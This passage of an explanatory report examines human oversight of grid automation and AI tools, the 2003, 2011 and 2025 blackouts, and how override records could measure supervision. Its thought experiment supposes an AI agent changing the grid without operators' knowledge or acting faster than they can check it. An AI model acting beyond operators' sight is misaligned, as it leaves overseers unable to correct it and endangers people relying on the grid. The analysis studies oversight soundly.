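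eGridGPT is closer to the control room but further from live use. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory presented it in 2024 as a design in which a language model interprets grid data and procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a simulated copy of the grid. The operator makes the final decision. The simulation could catch a suggestion that overloads a line, but only if the simulated copy matches the real grid.

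In December 2024, China's State Grid announced Guangming, a large AI model for the power industry whose intended uses include grid operation. Such announcements are hard to classify because "AI dispatch" could mean drafting a switching order, recommending it or sending it. They would be more useful if they specified what happens when the operator does nothing.

| System | Uses a learned model | In live use | Acts without approval |
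|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | No | Yes | Yes |
| NAZA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enedis's maintenance tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genie at CAISO | Yes | Pilot announced in 2025 | No, as a tool for outage reports |
| eGridGPT | Yes | No, a research design | No |

None of these systems has a "yes" in all three columns. No grid company appears to have published operating results for a learned agent that switches transmission lines without approval. The records of NAZA and automatic generation control can't substitute for such results, because both make a narrow range of adjustments using equations that engineers can inspect.

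NAZA offers a model for introducing such an agent. RTE started with a few small zones, restricted the controller to reversible actions, and kept protection equipment that works independently. RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028* calls for more distributed automation of this kind to handle uncertainty over very short periods. It also calls for research to anticipate the operational side effects of large-scale automation, including whether RTE will still be able to take lines out of service for maintenance.

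### What override records would show

None of the companies running these systems appears to have published how often operators override the software, reject its advice or miss its errors. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether operators are supervising effectively or have had nothing to correct. The number of systems in service doesn't show which is true, and neither does a long period without a blackout, since most errors never cause one.

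An override rate alone would not show whether human oversight is working. Suppose a software controller carries out or proposes 10,000 actions in a year and operators stop 100 of them. The rate is 1%, which could mean the software is excellent or operators rarely check it. To find out, the company would have to examine the actions operators stopped and a random sample of those they let through.

Say that 80 of the 100 stopped actions were wrong and 20 were fine. Engineers then review 500 of the other 9,900 and find 5 wrong ones, or 1%. That suggests about 99 wrong actions got through, so operators caught

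80 / (80 + 99) ≈ 45%

of the wrong actions. Because the sample contained only five errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 71%. A larger sample would narrow the range, and the review should look at storms separately.

For an advisory tool, the log should record both the plan the tool proposed and the plan the operator carried out. Operators may reject good advice because it arrived too late, or accept a plan and then change one switch. For a controller as fast as NAZA, engineers could replay a sample of its orders in a simulator and check whether each curtailment was necessary and sufficient, since counting vetoes would make little sense. They could also record how long operators took to notice a lost connection, and whether they restored preventive limits before the next line failed.

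## What blackout investigations show about operators and automation

When a large grid collapses, official investigators reconstruct what the operators knew and did, sometimes to the second. Their reports are the most detailed public record of people losing effective control of a real grid. The reports can show how control fails but not how often, because they don't cover the disturbances that operators stopped.

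The blackouts of 2003, 2011 and 2025 differ mainly in how long the operators had to respond. They had almost two hours in 2003, eleven minutes in 2011, and little more than a minute in 2025 once the voltage began its final rise.

### 2003: nobody knew the alarms had stopped

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The trouble began on FirstEnergy's grid in Ohio. The company's operators relied on a program that, according to IT World Canada, used visual and audible signals to alert them to events.

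| Eastern Daylight Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stops working |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines touch trees and disconnect, one after another |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects and sets off the cascade |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over |

The alarm program failed at 14:14, and the operators lost the first condition of effective control, knowing the state of the grid. The Register (2004) calls the failure "silent" because nothing on the operators' screens announced it, so the control room looked much like one with no problems to report.

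The operators had 112 minutes between the software failure and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, several times the 15 to 30 minutes that the National Research Council allows for a new situation, so they had enough time. But they lacked the information to judge what was happening, so the second condition was not met either. For most of that period, they could presumably still have changed the outcome, for instance by cutting off some customers to relieve the remaining lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded in its final report that the blackout "could have been prevented".

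The fourth condition, being able to take over, failed in an unusual way. The operators were already running the grid by hand and relied on software only to watch for trouble. When the software failed at 14:14, they had to do that job too, but nobody noticed.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, and does not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This is fair to the extent that somebody chose to run a control room without an independent check on its alarms, but it would be unfair to blame the operators on shift for not responding to alarms they never received. NERC later advised operators to monitor the alarm software itself, which directly addresses the lack of an independent check.

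### 2011: a cascade faster than the rules

On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona disconnected during maintenance work. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, describes an 11-minute cascade that left 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico without power.

| Pacific Daylight Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15:27 | The line disconnects, and its power shifts at once to lower-voltage networks further north |
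| Within 40 seconds | Two overloaded transformers in the Coachella Valley disconnect |
| The next ten minutes | More transformers, lines and generators disconnect, and automatic schemes cut off customers |
| About 15:38 | An automatic scheme separates San Diego from the grid to its north, and the San Diego area collapses |

The same line had disconnected several times before, most recently that July, without causing a cascade, so operators had some reason to think the grid could cope. FERC and NERC (2012) found in their joint inquiry that the grid was not in a secure N-1 state that afternoon. The first condition had therefore failed before 15:27, even though every screen looked normal. The companies' models did not fully represent their neighbours' grids and often ignored equipment below 100 kilovolts. The transformers that failed first fed a 92-kilovolt network, which was below that threshold.

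The second and third conditions failed almost as soon as the line was lost. The transformers' emergency rating was 110% of their normal rating, and their owner had set the relays to disconnect them at 127%. The power rerouted instantly, so the load jumped, whereas a gradual rise from 110% towards 127% might have given an operator time to act. The rules gave grid companies up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security, nearly three times as long as the whole cascade lasted.

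The reliability coordinator issued no directives in those 11 minutes, and the grid companies took only limited action. They probably could not have done much better by then, with a new situation unfolding across several companies' areas.

The fourth condition failed at the end. The scheme that cut San Diego off from the north worked as designed, but it removed the area's last route for imported power and led to the shutdown of a nuclear power station. It acted too quickly for anyone to intervene. The companies had not studied how such schemes would interact in plausible emergencies, and FERC and NERC argue that better studies would have led them to run more local power stations beforehand. Generation in San Diego and the neighbouring part of Mexico was 1,606 megawatts below its summer peak that day, though that extra capacity may not all have been available.

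### 2025: manual remedies against an automatic cascade

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators (TSOs), describes the official inquiry. Two people from unaffected TSOs led a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, found no single cause. The blackout was the first in Europe to result from excessively high voltage.

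Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it uses, and the surplus raises the voltage. Equipment such as a generator or a shunt reactor (a large coil that operators can connect to the grid) then has to absorb the surplus.

The following sequence comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the panel's report, and from Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish TSO's own account.

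| Central European Summer Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power swings back and forth across the grid, and voltage drops. Operators reconnect lines and cut exports to calm the swings, and disconnect shunt reactors to raise the voltage |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation begins, and operators again reconnect lines and cut exports |
| From 12:22 | Voltage climbs. Operators start reconnecting reactors and request a gas-fired power station in the south |
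| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly as wind and solar output falls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at their connection point rose from below 418 kilovolts to 424. Each further loss raised the voltage elsewhere and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain had little margin for these rises because it allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

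The next table sorts the voltage controls by who or what operated them. It draws on the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026); Power Magazine; and *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute.

| Equipment | Manual or automatic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Manual | About 58% of capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest |
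| Switching of lines | Manual | Reconnecting lines helped calm the oscillations but raised the voltage |
| Large conventional power stations | Mostly automatic, following a target from the TSO | Several absorbed less reactive power than required |
| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, but in proportion to output and regardless of voltage | As output fell, so did absorption |
| Adjustable transformers | Some of each | Automatic ones typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before adjusting |
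| Overvoltage protection at power plants | Automatic | It disconnected plants, some of them too early |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Automatic | It worked as designed, but could not stop the collapse and pushed the voltage up further |

Much of the fast equipment was therefore raising the voltage, while the operators' main tool for lowering it had to be switched manually.

According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. But they did know about a shortage of voltage-controlling power stations in the south, which they discussed in recorded phone calls that EPRI reviewed. Red Eléctrica and the panel disagree about when the warning signs began. Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing significant happened before noon, whereas the panel dates the first significant voltage variations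 to 10:30.

The second condition was already weak during the morning. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute stretch, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link to France. That is 24 actions, or an average of one every 25 seconds. At that rate, operators would have taken about 12 actions between runs of a contingency analysis that runs every five minutes. EPRI notes that the public reports it reviewed don't document which analysis tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or what those tools showed.

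The third condition failed at different times for different remedies. The gas-fired station needed an hour and a half to start. To be running at 12:32, it would have needed the order by

12:32 − 1:30 = 11:02,

an hour before the first serious oscillation. For the reactors, the last time to decide came much later. Even at one action every 25 seconds, operators could have completed only about three in the 78 seconds between 12:32:00 and 12:33:18. Hydroelectric stations start faster, and EPRI points out that the reports it saw do not explain why nobody called on them.

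By 12:32:57 the fourth condition had gone as well. Protection equipment was disconnecting plants by itself, and the operators had 27 seconds left.

The accounts disagree about who was responsible, and companies with a stake in the answer wrote or funded two of them. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. It worked from the panel's earlier factual report and focuses on the TSO's manual switching. Before that review appeared, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors worked correctly and that static equipment cannot make up for power stations that fail to regulate voltage. The panel found fault on both sides. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, because only one of the 67 companies that the Spanish government's committee consulted agreed to the publication of its data, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version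 of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

### A thought experiment: the same days with an AI agent

All three cases involved people working with conventional automation, so they provide no direct evidence about AI agents. What follows is conjecture and assumes that each control room had an agent that looked for remedies and either needed human approval to act or acted alone under human supervision.

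In Ohio, an agent that read the line measurements directly could have noticed the first lost line at 15:05 and proposed a remedy. The operator would have had an hour to review it, which is enough time for an approval gate. But the agent would have reported an emergency while the alarm display showed no alarms, and an operator who trusted the display might have rejected a correct plan.

A supervised agent could have acted without convincing anyone first. But if its notices had gone through the failed alarm program, it would have been changing the grid without the operators' knowledge, and they could not have supervised it. Either version could also have made things worse if it waited for an alarm before starting work, because its silence, added to that of the alarm program, would have given the operators more reason to relax.

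We can apply the earlier timing example to Arizona and California, with one minute for the agent to plan, six for the operator to review and six to carry out the remedy.

1 + 6 + 6 = 13 minutes

If the remedy had needed approval, it would have come two minutes after the 11-minute cascade ended, even with only one plan to review. Without the review, it would have taken seven minutes, which is too late for the Coachella Valley transformers but perhaps soon enough to prevent the blackout in San Diego.

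The supervised agent would have needed a good model of the grid, though, and the companies didn't have one. An agent whose model left out the 92-kilovolt network might have relieved a large line by pushing even more power through the small ones. Human operators have also missed risks because of poor models. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil in which the system operator didn't see a risk because models of wind and solar plants were inaccurate, and the loss of one line led to about 30 million people losing supply.

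An agent would have been most useful here the day before the blackout. It could have searched for failures in neighbouring areas that no single company had studied, and proposed running more power stations near San Diego. An operator would have had time to review that plan, so waiting for approval would not have delayed it.

The Spanish blackout is the strongest case for letting equipment act without approval, but doing so doesn't require AI. The expert panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors. According to EPRI, RTE already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. EPRI also cites a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, when 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

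An AI agent that controlled the reactors under supervision could have acted in time too, but it might have done harm earlier. The first oscillation had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, so each swing lasted

1 / 0.63 ≈ 1.6 seconds.

Ordinary SCADA measurements arrive every few seconds. An agent that relied on them would have measured the voltage at arbitrary points of its swing, which reached 30 kilovolts in places, and might have connected and disconnected reactors as the readings changed. The operators reconnected lines and cut exports to calm the oscillations, but both steps raised the voltage. An agent with the same goal would have taken these steps sooner, and perhaps more thoroughly.

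With an approval gate, the agent could have proposed at 12:23 that the operators reconnect all the remaining reactors as one batch. A six-minute review would have ended at 12:29, leaving three minutes for the switching. An operator could reasonably have refused at that point, because voltage had been too low only minutes before and a third oscillation could have pulled it down again. By 12:33, that refusal would have proved disastrous.

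A warning at 11:02 would have been more useful. An agent that tracked the deadline for deciding on each remedy could have told the operators then that the gas-fired station was about to become useless for the next hour and a half. But starting the station would have cost money, and in the recordings the operators cited the market's price order as an obstacle to getting more generation in the south. EPRI could not tell whether they believed they had the authority to depart from that order. If operators don't feel free to approve an expensive option, an approval gate gives them little control.

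### Would an AI-related incident show up in the records?

Investigators did not list AI advice or the actions of an AI agent among the published causes of these three blackouts. Smaller cases involving AI would be hard to find in official incident statistics. Europe's classification scale sorts incidents mainly by physical effects, such as lost generation, disconnected customers or abnormal voltage, and it has time thresholds.

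Under these thresholds, the overvoltage in Spain that brought down two countries' grids did not qualify as a voltage incident. The voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report that appears in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), and the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations before the overvoltage did not qualify either. The day received the scale's highest rating because it ended in a blackout.

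If an agent switched the wrong line, the voltage jumped for 20 seconds, and the operator reversed the action before any equipment disconnected, the event would not count as an incident on this scale. Yet a grid company would most want to study this kind of event, since it shows both an agent's error and an operator's successful correction. Companies that give agents any authority would have to log such near misses themselves.
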